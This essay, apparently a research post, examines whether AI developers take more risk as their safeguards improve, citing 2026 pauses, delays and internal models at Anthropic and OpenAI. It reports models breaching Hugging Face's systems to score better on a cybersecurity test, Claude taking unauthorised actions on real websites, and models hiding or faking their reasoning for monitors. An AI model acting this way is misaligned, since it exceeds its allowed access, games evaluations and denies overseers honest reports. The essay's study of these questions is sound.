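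Some evaluations reduce risk because they test the safeguard rather than the model's abilities. *Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for ways around the company's filters against biological weapons. Anthropic wanted the system to find weaknesses at least as serious as those found by all the outside participants in its bug bounties, which pay people to break the filters. It declared the goal met in October 2026, after comparing the system with bounties it had run from April to September. The company can repair each weakness such a test finds. The test also reduces the danger of overconfidence, because it measures how far a safeguard falls short of how well it is supposed to work.

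### Evidence that developers hold back

The record for the second half of 2026 contains several examples of AI developers showing meaningful restraint. In 2024, one of Trammell's commenters had doubted that developers were restrained enough for a safety improvement to make them less so.

| When in 2026 | What the company did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI paused training | A breach of the AI company Hugging Face by its models |
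| Summer | Anthropic paused some training for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work | Unauthorised actions by Claude during tests |
| August | OpenAI introduced new safety practices for Astra | Potentially critical cybersecurity risks |
| October | Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations | Unintended actions by Claude on real websites |
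| November | Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks | Time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment |

OpenAI's pause came after its models broke into other companies' systems to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's own report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, is the source for the October suspension.

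The first four measures followed an incident or an alarming test result, which suggests that both companies become more careful when they think the danger has grown. Risk compensation is the same response in the other direction, so these episodes make it more plausible that the companies would also take more risk if they felt safer. They don't establish this, because a frightening event may change a company's behaviour much more than a gradual improvement in its safeguards does.

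One detail of Anthropic's summer pause does point to the second half of the pattern. Each team that the company moved to security work had to meet certain security criteria before it could go back to its old job, so better security would lead directly to more work on products and new models. This was a sensible written plan to resume a riskier activity once a protection was in place.

The November delay is better evidence of restraint because no incident forced it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains the thinking behind it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He believes that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies should slow down enough to keep it safe. He gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic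 would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

Confidence in safety is thus one of Anthropic's stated reasons for continuing to build AI. Amodei could be accused of risk compensation, since work that strengthens this confidence also strengthens the case for building more powerful models. He would presumably reply that the confidence is justified and that a world in which only less careful companies continued would be more dangerous. Whether the confidence is justified depends on how well the safety work succeeds, but the second argument would be a reason to continue even if that work succeeded less well, so the decision depends less on safeguards than it first appears.

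Six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports Amodei's point that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the delay uses up nearly half of it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic said it might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, and that it was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

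The financial cost may have been smaller. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, such as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough against encryption that had spread over the weekend. But if investors reward visible caution, a company might present a delay it needed for other reasons as a safety measure.

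Amodei proposes that the law require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. A company in a race would be expected to choose a shorter wait for itself, because it would lose ground to its rivals by waiting alone but not if they all had to wait.

### Models kept inside the companies

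OpenAI and Anthropic are also holding back models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

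Anonymous sources can't show how many employees share these views, and people with strong worries are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the companies' replies support the main point. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

Anthropic also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the company was getting valuable work from a model that outsiders couldn't use. Unreleased models also breached Hugging Face. A count of releases is therefore an incomplete measure of a company's restraint, because a company can limit its releases and still take considerable risks with the models it uses internally.

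Internal use is a likely place for risk compensation because the company has more control and fewer people are watching. If a developer gave an unreleased model more access to its systems because monitoring had improved, no launch announcement would record the change. Anthropic's Risk Reports should record some of these changes, since they cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The company must also publish its analysis within 30 days of deciding that it is using such a model, but by then it has already accepted the risk.

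Researchers told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them. If so, a safeguard that relies on reading a model's reasoning protects less with each generation. Staff who remember that it used to work may trust it as much as before, which would give them a false sense of safety even though the safeguard itself hasn't changed.

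### What would have happened without the safeguard

To measure how much developers offset a safeguard by taking more risk, researchers would need to compare what a company released with what it would have released without the safeguard. Company records cover only the actual release, including the conditions for it and the reasons the company chose to make public.

Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos, the same model as Fable with looser safeguards, which suggests that without Fable's filters it would have kept the model from most people. But Anthropic could restrict Mythos and still earn revenue from the model because it was already selling Fable to everyone else. Without a protected version to sell, it would have had to give up most of that revenue or accept more risk, and its treatment of Mythos doesn't show which it would have chosen.

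Companies' published reasons for releasing a model also can't show whether a safeguard led to the release. Two companies could honestly make the same announcement, that a new filter allowed them to release a model to everyone, even if one had already decided to launch that month with or without the filter and the other would have cancelled the launch without it. The filter would have reduced harm in the first case. In the second, it would have led to harm that would not otherwise have occurred, along with whatever good the model did.

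Changes in the rules also make comparisons over time difficult. Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and revised the one for new biological weapons in May. It described the May revision as a way to track the danger more closely, which may well be right. But when a later model stays below a revised threshold, that result can't be compared directly with a result from before the change.

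Anthropic's six-week delay in training is the clearest act of restraint, but it has the same problem. Anthropic measured the delay against its own earlier plan, and outsiders don't know when training was originally due to start, or whether better safeguards the year before had already made that date earlier.
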